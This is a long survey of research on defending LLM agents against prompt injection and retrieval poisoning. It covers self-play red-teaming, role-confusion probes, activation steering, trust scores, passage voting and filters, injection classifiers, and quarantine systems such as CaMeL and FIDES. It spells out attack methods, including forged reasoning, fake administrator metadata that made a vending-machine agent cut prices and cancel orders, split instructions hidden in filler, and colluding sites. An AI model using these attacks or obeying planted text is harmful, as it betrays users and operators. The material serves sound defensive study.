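In each round, the software chooses a task, a place where an outsider could write (such as the body of an email) and a goal for the attacker (such as leaking a key). The attacker tries out texts on the defending model, studies the responses and submits a final version. It earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal without changing anything a real outsider could not change. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Both models then learn from the result. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on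 one style of attack, so the researchers trained it against many defenders.

OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. It then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that no human-written attack from the Gray Swan competition had worked on GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the model in the same scenarios succeeded. On harder attacks and types of task held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the test.

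The 4% figure counts attempts, so a persistent attacker could probably break a larger share of scenarios. It also comes from the attacker that supplied the training examples, and a different attacker might find other weaknesses. OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection than its best model had four months earlier, but in direct injection the attack comes from the user, not from retrieved content. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

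GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included invented metadata that labeled the message as coming from a trusted administrator, and the agent accepted the label.

### Why a model mistakes a stranger for the user

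In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why models accept such labels. An agent's software wraps each passage in tags that give its role, such as user message, tool result or the model's own reasoning. They wanted to know whether a model identifies the speaker from these tags or from the style of the text.

They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the tags of five different roles. For each token, they recorded the model's hidden state h, the list of numbers it computes while processing that token. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to work out the tag from those numbers. The wording was the same under every tag, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a new token, it gives a probability for each role, and the researchers call one of these Userness:

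Userness = P(user | h)

The researchers next applied the probe to real conversations. In one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. Across four models, text written like a user's message had a Userness of 76% to 88% even inside tool tags. When style and tag disagreed, the models represented the text mostly according to its style.

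This affected whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts, a web page contained the same command to leak a file, which the researchers introduced in 212 different ways. Some introductions claimed that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers accounted for which role the introduction claimed.

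Imitating the model's own reasoning was even more effective. Against most of the tested models, ordinary injections in a web page worked in 0% to 2% of attempts, but adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. In separate tests with harmful requests from users, forged reasoning worked almost as often with an absurd excuse (60%) as with a plausible one (63%). Rewriting the forgeries in a different style while keeping the same arguments cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

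Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known attacks by memorising their patterns rather than by recognising who is speaking. GPT-5.6's results do not settle whether they are right. In direct injection tests, GPT-5.1, which had instruction hierarchy training but no self-play, resisted 5.2% of forged-reasoning attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But GPT-Red had discovered the same attack, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to spot forged reasoning without getting better at recognising sources in general.

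The explanation may also fit some models better than others. Russinovich repeated part of the analysis and found that successful attacks had higher Userness on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B.

### Changing the model's internal state

CounterSteer, Russinovich's own defence, does not rely on the model to respect a label. The software uses the label to decide which tokens to edit, then changes the model's hidden states as it reads them. To find the right change, Russinovich compared closely matched cases in which the model either obeyed or ignored a planted instruction. The difference between the average hidden states in the two groups gives a direction d, with length 1. For every token in a tool result, at a few of the model's layers, the software replaces the hidden state h with:

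h′ = |h| × (h − s·d) / |h − s·d|

The number s sets the strength of the edit, and the rest of the formula keeps the length of h the same. With h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and s = 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), which the formula rescales to (0, 5).

A direction can accompany obedience without causing it, so Russinovich tested whether subtracting a direction made attacks fail and adding it made them succeed more often. One direction he rejected cleanly separated attacks from harmless text, but removing it left the success rate at about 30%. On Gemma-4-31B, every attack in the test already succeeded, so adding the direction could not raise the success rate, and he could confirm only that subtracting it made attacks fail.

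The table shows results on 180 AgentDojo scenarios. The last column gives the number of ordinary tasks completed with the defence as a share of those completed without it.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
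| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss-20b does not count unusual spaces and dashes in its answers as errors. The benchmark normally does, which lowers the figure to 85.2%. The edit also made the model worse at reasoning about the edited text. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions placed inside that text fell by 10.8 percentage points.

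With CounterSteer, an attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds succeeded in 17.5% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b, down from 67.3% without the defence. CounterSteer was weaker when the attacker wanted to change one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the account number in a payment. A search through 24 wordings found a successful attack in 13 of 18 such cases. In these attacks, the model quotes the attacker's text in its own reasoning and then adopts it. The edit doesn't cover this copy because it is outside the tool result.

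In 36 of the 180 scenarios, the user had told the agent to act on instructions in a document. All the attacks that still worked on gpt-oss-20b were in this group, as were all nine that got past SecAlign. A perfect record of who wrote the document would not have helped much, because the user had given the document authority without specifying its limits.

CounterSteer also requires access to the model's internals, so it is an option for a company that runs an open-weight model but not for a customer who rents a model over the internet.

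### Tagging the source of an idea

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding, an attack that gets a research agent to judge products by an invented measure without giving the agent any instructions. One defence, their own provenance tagging, records where the agent got the idea for a search.

Suppose a buying guide introduces a "Humidity Tolerance Index" and the agent decides to search for it. The software checks how many of the sites read so far have mentioned the term. If only one has, it tags the search as prompted by a single source and gives the same label to any new pages the search finds. The agent is instructed not to let criteria or claims supported only by such pages decide its conclusion. This is because a search for an invented term will find pages that mention it, so those pages do not independently confirm that the measure matters.

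Of the other three defences, injection detection uses a language model to discard pages that try to command an AI. Query anchoring discards follow-up searches whose embeddings are too far from the user's question, and verification prompting tells the agent to cross-check its sources. Each figure below covers 160 runs with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Defence | Chose best product, no attack | Chose attacker's product, planted instruction | Chose attacker's product, agenda seeding | Chose best product, agenda seeding |
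|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Injection detection | 100% | 0% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Query anchoring | 100% | 1.9% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Verification prompting | 86.2% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 78.1% |

Injection detection caught every page with a planted instruction and wrongly discarded no pages, but the agenda seeding pages contained no planted instructions to detect. The detection step also increased the amount of text the models processed by about 69%.

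Query anchoring failed because searches for the invented measure are still about the product. The cut-off removed only 39% of those searches, along with 9% of normal ones. A stricter cut-off would have removed many more normal searches.

Verification prompting reduced the attack's success most, but the agent named no top product in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. A buyer is better off with no recommendation than with the attacker's, but she still has to do the research herself.

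Provenance tagging was the only defence that clearly lowered the attack's success without making ordinary research worse. It prevented 8 of the 32 wrong choices and caused no new ones. The effect was small because the tag appeared in only 21% of the attacked runs. The attacker's three pages were on three different sites, so the measure looked independently supported whenever the first search returned two of them. The tagging rule also covers only acronyms and capitalised phrases, so a seller might avoid it by writing "humidity tolerance" in lower case, though Luo and colleagues did not test this.

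They did test an attacker who knew how the tagging worked. He replaced one of his three pages with a second buying guide on another site, so that two guides recommended the invented measure from the start. This attack succeeded in 18.8% of runs without a defence and 17.5% with provenance tagging, a difference of two runs out of 160. With verification prompting, it succeeded in 6.9%.

The tagging software correctly recorded which site each page came from, but it could not detect that the same person controlled both sites. Luo and colleagues suggest looking for links between publishers, checking each page's history and recording when a term first appeared. An attacker can evade some of these checks by waiting or editing established pages, but both take more effort than registering another domain.

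## Tests of trust scores and content screening

A provenance label records who published a text, but the model still has to judge how much to trust it. Developers can use other software for part of that judgement, to score websites, compare retrieved passages with one another, or search their wording for signs of an attack.

### TrustRank

One of the earliest trust scores comes from web search. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, changed one part of PageRank, the link-based score that spammers had learned to inflate with link farms. PageRank gives every page the same small starting score. TrustRank gives a starting score only to pages that a person has checked and approved, so other pages can get trust only through links:

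T(p) = (1 − d) × s(p) + d × Σ T(q)/L(q)

If p is an approved page, s(p) is 1 divided by the number of approved pages; otherwise it is 0. The rest of the formula is the same as PageRank's, so trust weakens with each step away from the approved pages.

In the earlier example of a four-page web, the dishonest printer seller's two sites linked only to each other, and so did the review site and the rival printer maker's site. Suppose an inspector approves only the review site.

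| Page | PageRank, link farm | TrustRank, link farm | TrustRank, link farm and one comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review site | 0.250 | 0.541 | 0.235 |
| Rival maker | 0.250 | 0.459 | 0.100 |
| Seller's main page | 0.250 | 0 | 0.360 |
| Seller's second site | 0.250 | 0 | 0.306 |

The link farm gets the seller no trust until he posts a comment on the review site with a link to his main page. His page then scores higher than the site the inspector approved. A web this small exaggerates the effect, but the example shows that TrustRank depends on good pages seldom linking to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues named two exceptions. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, and they build pages with useful content, such as copies of software manuals, to attract links from honest sites.

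The researchers tested the method on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. A program picked sites from which a reader could reach much of the web by following links. Gyöngyi inspected 1,250 of them and approved 178. He required each approved site to have an identifiable authority in control of its contents, such as a government body, a university or a company.

They then compared TrustRank with PageRank on 748 sites that Gyöngyi had classified by hand, the same sites used for one of the earlier spam figures. They divided each ranking into 20 groups. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. TrustRank moved the spam sites in the second-highest PageRank group down by seven groups on average.

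The score was less useful for lower-ranked sites. In the eleventh TrustRank group, 31% of the sites were spam. A search engine that trusted only the top ten groups would have rejected 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sites it trusted would still have been spam. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they got no trust whether or not they were honest. An agent that relied on such a score would be fairly safe among famous sites but would ignore many small, honest reviewers.

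### A vote among passages

Private document collections have no links to count, and even a trusted site can carry a false page. Another approach is to compare the retrieved passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, in which the language model answers the question several times, reading a different passage each time, and the software combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

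When the possible answers are fixed in advance, the software can take a simple vote. Suppose an attacker can get m planted passages into the results, pushing out the m lowest-ranked genuine ones. The winner among the remaining genuine passages is certain to win the whole vote if:

lead over the runner-up > m

Suppose the office manager asks whether the rival's printer or the seller's is cheaper to run. The agent retrieves five genuine passages. The fourth-ranked passage favours the seller, and the other four favour the rival.

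| Planted passages | Genuine votes left | Genuine lead | Certificate | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rival 3, seller 1 | 2 | Holds, since 2 > 1 | Rival wins 3–2 |
| 3 | Rival 2, seller 0 | 2 | Lapses, since 2 < 3 | Seller wins 3–2 |

With one planted passage, the certificate holds regardless of what the passage says or how much the attacker knows about the system. This is much stronger than a low attack success rate, which covers only the attacks that were tested. But the certificate depends on the number of planted passages, which the operator has to assume. It also guarantees only that the attacker cannot change the winning answer, which will still be wrong if most of the genuine pages are wrong.

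Votes are harder to count when the model writes its answers freely, because it can word the same answer differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with small models and ten Google results per question. With one planted passage, they could certify correct answers under the worst possible attack for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice news questions and 31% to 38% of news questions with short written answers. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted. Under two real attacks, the keyword version with Mistral-7B answered 72% of the news questions correctly, and the attacks succeeded on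 15%.

RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to combine facts from different passages, and Xiang and colleagues left questions that require combining them to future work. Comparing printers is often such a question, because one page may give the price and another the cost of toner.

### Removing passages that contradict the rest

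*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has a model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers only to choose passages. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another, and the main model reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the software prefers the one with higher-ranked pages, using the search ranking as a trust score.

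The table shows the share of news questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly when one of ten passages contained a planted instruction.

| Defence | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG also did better on long answers, because it gives the model whole passages instead of just keywords. When a small Llama model wrote short biographies with no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 73 out of 100, compared with RobustRAG's 56.

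Shen and colleagues proved that a planted passage becomes exponentially less likely to survive as the number of passages grows, if at most a fifth are planted and the contradiction checker makes few errors. With a perfect checker, the method removes every planted passage if fewer than half the passages are planted.

The proof counts any contradiction between two genuine passages as an error. If two of ten passages are planted, the eight genuine ones form 28 pairs, and the proof's condition holds only if, on average, fewer than about 6% of those pairs (fewer than two) contradict each other. That may be realistic for a question about who won an election, but it is less so for one about which printer is best, because honest reviewers often disagree.

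For larger sets of results, the software repeatedly draws two passages at random, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compares the resulting answers. With the weights that Shen and colleagues used for 50 results, the top-ranked page appears in about 19% of the draws and the last in about 0.1%. An attacker with a new, low-ranked page therefore has little influence, but one who edits a popular forum thread gets the thread's high rank.

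### Grouping passages that look alike

Voting fails when most of the passages are planted. *TrustRAG*, by Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), relies on planted texts often being similar, since the same program usually wrote them all for the same question. The software first sorts the passages into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group whose members are suspiciously similar. The language model then writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining passages and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

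The researchers tested these defences with the PoisonedRAG attack, which plants false claims, on 100 general-knowledge questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the attack succeeded with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of passages planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, grouping only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
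| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Grouping is weakest against a single planted passage, because there is no similar passage to group it with. It can even help the attacker by removing genuine passages, which also look alike when they agree. Zhou and colleagues added a word-overlap check to prevent these removals, but it did not eliminate the problem. On another question collection, a single planted instruction succeeded against GPT-4o on 28% of questions without a defence and 35% with grouping alone.

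The second stage makes up for most of this weakness. Even when every passage was planted, the full system answered 83% of the questions correctly, presumably because the model already knew many of the answers; it answered 70% correctly without any retrieved passages. That knowledge is much less useful for a question about this month's printer prices, where the agent searches the web because the model doesn't know the answer.

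An attacker might also make the planted texts less alike. Zhou and colleagues tried this by generating texts with varied styles and arguments, and these succeeded on only 1% to 9% of questions with another model. That is encouraging, but the texts varied in a fixed way, and the researchers did not let an attacker revise them repeatedly against the filter. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also removes tightly grouped passages, again assuming that planted texts share a template.

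The measured success of these defences depends heavily on the test. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which presents a newer filter based on agreement between passages, reports a 6% attack success rate for RobustRAG and 3% for its own method. Its tests used the same model, attack and question collection as the table above, but the undefended system gave the attacker's answer on only 38% of questions.

### Filters for poisoned passages

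A planted passage has to match the question and also push an answer, so it often repeats the words of both. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter around this habit. A small language model first answers the question from one passage. The software then finds the words in the passage that are similar to words in the question or the answer, and calculates:

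density = occurrences of those words / number of different words in the passage

If a planted text has 30 different words and the related words occur 18 times, its density is 0.6. A genuine buying guide with 120 different words and 24 such occurrences has a density of 0.2. A threshold of 0.4 would remove the planted text and keep the guide. Lowering the threshold would remove more planted texts but also more genuine passages.

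The attacker can also adjust his text to pass the threshold. Adding 60 new, unrelated words lowers its density to 18/90, or 0.2, but may also make it a worse match for the question. Edemacu and colleagues' second filter combines density with other measures and learns from labelled examples, so the operator need not choose a density threshold by hand. But the filter needs examples of planted text, and a different attack may not resemble them.

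In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested five defences, including RobustRAG and TrustRAG, against attacks that used a single passage of up to 100 words. In their own attack, the passage names the correct answer, denies it and explains why the false one should replace it. The defences made attacks succeed less often, but each still let some through in some settings, even though the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

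A lower attack success rate can also hide new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. They found that defences prevented some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in other cases. A filter could do this by discarding the genuine passages that outweighed a planted one. If a defence stops 30 attacks in 100 but causes 10 new failures, the success rate falls by 20 points, and that figure doesn't show the new failures.

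### Classifiers that look for orders

An injection classifier is a model trained to estimate how likely a text is to contain instructions meant for an AI system. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software removes the text or stops the agent. Such classifiers can work well against plain, familiar attacks. But two general-purpose guard models stopped only about a quarter of the successful attacks on the INFUSE benchmark, and attackers who could revise their texts often got past dedicated classifiers.

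False alarms matter because planted instructions are rare. The large scan of Common Crawl found about 8 in every million pages. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. In a million pages, it would flag about 8 real instructions and 10,000 clean pages, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If an agent discards flagged pages, it would lose about one clean page in a task that requires reading 100, which is probably acceptable. Asking users to review every alarm would be much worse, because they would soon learn to dismiss them.

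Classifiers also tend to check one text at a time. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split the attacker's instruction into two incomplete pieces, hid them in about 8,000 tokens of filler, and added a cue telling the agent to combine them. An automated search then revised the pieces and the cue based on the target agent's responses, running the agent up to 129 times per search.

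The attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average across seven models, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that kept the instruction whole and used no filler. Success rates ranged from 8.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 91.4% for Gemma-4-31B. In a test on four of the models, fragments never worked without filler but succeeded in 75.3% of cases with it. Whole instructions with the same amount of filler succeeded in 25.3% of cases.

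When Lee and colleagues put the pieces in separate tool results, the attack still succeeded in 40.7% of cases, or 47.6% with twice as much filler. A classifier that checks each result separately would never receive the whole instruction. However, they measured whether agents obeyed, not whether classifiers missed the fragments, and they left tests against stronger defences to future work. The cue is an order, so a classifier might learn to recognise it. The operator could also screen the agent's whole context at once, but this would cost more.

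A planted claim or criterion leaves even less to detect, so the agenda seeding pages passed the injection check. Lowering the check's threshold wouldn't help, because a false durability result has the same form as a true one.

### Defences against planted forum comments

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the WARP attack on research agents, tested whether simpler precautions would stop a short promotional comment on a page that agents often retrieve. The most direct precaution was to block eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit. Blocking a site necessarily stops any comment planted there.

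They measured the cost by running the agent Co-STORM on 176 questions with and without the block.

| Measure | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Report length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

According to the paper's summary, blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss in quality is very small. Zhang and colleagues point out that the quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it may not capture the loss of first-hand experience. Someone trying to cancel a difficult contract, for example, may learn more from other customers than from the company's website. The agent also did not search for replacements, so each report had fewer sources. The results don't show how much a user would lose,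 but for many subjects blocking may be more worthwhile than the summary suggests.

The researchers also tried to detect the planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Gibberish has high perplexity, so this check could catch early poisoning attacks. They compared 300 ordinary excerpts with 300 that contained planted text. The planted text was slightly less surprising than ordinary forum writing, so the usual filter, which removes high-perplexity text, would have removed more honest comments than planted ones. Reversing the filter would not help much. The best of three related measures would rank a planted excerpt as more suspicious than an ordinary one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues also found that the perplexity of clean and planted passages overlapped considerably.

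Checking the finished report was no more reliable. With Co-STORM, attacked reports had an average similarity of 0.857 to the reports the agent wrote on the same questions without the attack, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.723 to each other. One added recommendation changes little of a long report, and an operator would not normally have a clean version for comparison.

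A language model could also screen each retrieved text. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-generated content would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They did not test how accurate the screening would be. A smaller trained classifier would cost less, but nobody has a labelled collection of planted and honest comments to train it on, and attackers would change their style after each update. The classifier would also be likely to delete honest comments that recommend a product.

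### Trusted sites with untrusted authors

Giving a whole website one trust score assumes that its content is equally honest throughout. In 2004, Gyöngyi left 22 sites that hosted personal pages out of the TrustRank evaluation because so many people wrote on them that he could not call the sites good or bad. An agent that reads Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia regularly gets content from sites with many writers.

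Software could score pages or authors instead of sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues noted that the problem with personal pages would not arise if they rated each page separately. Rating pages works when each page has one author, but a forum thread has many, so the software would need to score each comment. It could base that score on the age of the account, the author's record in that community, or how often moderators had removed the author's posts.

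There is little direct evidence on whether author scores would protect research agents, and some reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues cite an editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history for Chinese Wikipedia, which went undetected for over a decade. A score based on length of service would probably have rated this editor highly. Attackers can also buy or steal old accounts, just as criminals once hacked university websites for their search rankings. Author scores would at least keep a new account from benefiting fully from a popular thread's reputation, and would make an attack slower and more expensive to prepare.

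Communities also differ in how well they moderate themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Reddit which found much more moderation in highly organised communities, while some others consistently upvoted posts from unreliable sources. Scoring each community separately might therefore be more useful than giving all of Reddit one score, but a score based on votes would reward the communities that promote unreliable sources.

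### Manufactured agreement

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both treat agreement among retrieved pages as a sign of truth, but an attacker who controls enough of the pages can make them agree. Researchers disagree about how realistic this is. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), which presents another filter that assumes an honest majority, argues that planting and maintaining a majority of the passages would cost too much to be practical. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that getting several pages past a search engine's spam defences is difficult.

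Those arguments are fairly strong for a popular question on the open web. They are weaker for private collections, where PoisonedRAG supplied nearly all of the retrieved passages in one test. They also give little reassurance about obscure subjects. If only two honest pages discuss a new printer, three planted pages are a majority. If the seller invented the measure of quality, every page about it may be the seller's own.

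One possible remedy is to count independent sources instead of pages. In the vote with three planted passages, the seller won 3–2. If the software could detect that he controlled all three, it could count them as one vote, and the rival would win 2–1. To detect common control, it might check for shared owners, network addresses, registration dates or wording.

TrustRAG's grouping stage roughly checks whether passages share an origin by looking for similar wording. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 93% to 2% when 40% of the passages were planted. The provenance tagging tested against agenda seeding counted websites instead, and it lost nearly all its effect when the attacker put a second buying guide on another site.

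Honest sources are often not independent. Ten news sites may repeat one press release, and ten reviewers may copy the same figure from a manufacturer's specification sheet. A check that discounted repetition would correctly count these copies as one piece of evidence, but it would also make a true and widely reported fact look poorly supported. An attacker who writes three different articles on three unconnected domains might then appear more independent than the honest press.

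## Tests of quarantine between untrusted text and actions

Quarantine limits what a fooled model can do, on the assumption that filters and trust scores will not keep all of an attacker's text away from it. It separates reading from acting, so the component that reads untrusted text cannot choose or trigger actions, and the one that chooses actions never reads that text. This separation does not depend on recognising an attack, so a better-worded attack should not weaken it. That is an advantage because the swarm of attacking agents that Kurakin and colleagues built eventually broke even their most resistant model in about a third of scenarios.

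### Willison's dual-model pattern

In April 2023, two months after Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program between them stores the quarantined model's output in variables. The privileged model can refer to a variable by name but does not receive its contents.

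*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The privileged model calls the email tool, and the emails go into a variable. It then uses the quarantined model to summarise that variable's contents, and the summary goes into a second variable. Finally, it calls the messaging tool with the name of the second variable as the message.

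If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no email tool, and the privileged model never reads the instruction. But the attacker can still affect what the colleague receives. Costa and colleagues note that an email could get the quarantined model to write an empty summary.

### CaMeL and the printer order

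CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends Willison's pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that separating the two models protects the plan, but an attacker can still manipulate the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and checks that record before each call.

In the running example, the office manager asks for the best office printer under $300. CaMeL's planner (the privileged model) writes a short program from that request alone, before the agent opens any web page. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line and calls the reader (the quarantined model) where the program requires it.

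| Step | Carried out by | Result | Recorded origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for office printer reviews | Interpreter | Text of several pages | Web |
| List each printer's name, price and rating | Reader | A table of printers | Web |
| Drop printers at $300 or more and pick the highest rated | Interpreter | One printer | Web, using the manager's price limit |
| Check the order against the policy | Interpreter | Permission or refusal | Operator's policy |
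| Order one printer for the office | Interpreter | A completed order | Printer from the web, address from the manager |

The policy is a small piece of code that the operator writes for each tool. A policy for ordering might require that the delivery address come from the manager and that the price stay under her limit. If the dishonest printer seller hides an instruction on his page to send the printer to his own warehouse, the reader cannot place an order. It could put the warehouse address into its table, but the program never uses an address from that table. If the program did, the interpreter would find that the address came from the web and block the call.

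### Labels in FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a related system called FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public or secret or, in a finer version, a list of the people who may read the data.

When the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted. Its permitted readers are those who may read both:

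readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if the manager and the accountant may read a price quote, and the manager and the head of personnel may read a salary list, only the manager may read a document that combines them.

FIDES uses these labels to enforce two main rules. A tool call with real consequences can go ahead only if it was based on trusted data. A call that sends information out can go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that information. The operator can adjust the rules for each tool, for example by requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but allowing untrusted text in its body.

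FIDES hides only data that would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret, because hiding every tool result would leave the planner with little to work from. For an email, it might show the planner the sender's address but replace the body with a variable.

The planner sometimes has to know something about the hidden text. If a user asks the agent to create a calendar event when an email requests a meeting, the planner must find out whether such an email exists. FIDES can limit the reader to answering "yes" or "no" and then show the planner the answer. A choice among n fixed answers carries at most log₂(n) bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, far too little to hold an instruction.

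A one-bit answer can still steer a decision. If the question is whether the seller's printer is the best one, the seller needs only a false "yes". Costa and colleagues left the restricted answer formats out of the version they tested because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

### What noninterference guarantees

Computer scientists call the strongest form of this separation noninterference. Let I be the trusted input, including the user's request, and let D be the untrusted text. A(I, D) is the full list of actions that the agent takes, with all their details. With any random choices held fixed, noninterference requires:

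A(I, D) = A(I, D′) for every D and D′

Full quarantine requires that changing the untrusted text not change the agent's actions at all. An agent shopping for a printer would then order the same one regardless of the reviews, so reading them would be pointless.

CaMeL's fixed plan offers a weaker guarantee, which researchers call control-flow integrity:

path taken ∈ Paths(I)

Paths(I) is the set of routes through the program that the planner wrote before reading anything. Untrusted text can supply values and determine which branch the interpreter follows, but it cannot add steps to the program. In the printer program, the seller can influence which printer the agent orders but cannot make it send an email, because the program has no step for that.

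For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of the particular sequence of steps that the agent took starting from d₁. Then:

g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all public data

The agent cannot copy a secret into a public place, but its choice of actions may still reveal something about the secret. If it orders extra printers only when a confidential file mentions new staff, the shop that sells them can guess that the office is growing, even though no text from the file has left the company. Costa and colleagues decided against full noninterference because it would effectively ban every public action after the agent had used a tool that might read secrets.

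These guarantees hold only if the interpreter works correctly, the labels are right, and the operator has written suitable policies. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and they exclude leaks through timing. The assumption about tool descriptions may fail in practice. *SPA* (2026), which applies similar methods to agents that keep data between requests, points out that the planner reads tool names and descriptions when it chooses a tool, so an attacker who can write a description can reach the planner directly.

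### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on three parts of the AgentDojo benchmark (banking, travel and the chat service Slack). Their attacker was a language model that revised each planted text over six rounds, with only the text's success rate as feedback and no information about which defence was in use. The table gives the share of 57 user tasks completed when there was no attack, and the attack success rate across 389 pairings of a user task with an attacker's task.

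| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most secure defence overall, and revising the attacks hardly helped the attacker. The same revisions raised the attack success rate against the classifier PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini. But CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an operator would give up about 30 percentage points of task completion to prevent attacks that succeeded in only 1.8% of cases. That would not be worthwhile unless the agent handles something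 valuable or faces much stronger attackers.

A narrower check may let agents complete more tasks. ROPE, another defence in the comparison, tracks only the values that go into sensitive parts of a tool call, such as a payment's recipient, and blocks the call if any of those values came from untrusted text. With GPT-4o-mini, agents using ROPE completed 59.6% of tasks, and 4.4% of attacks got through. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so a comparison by another team would be useful.

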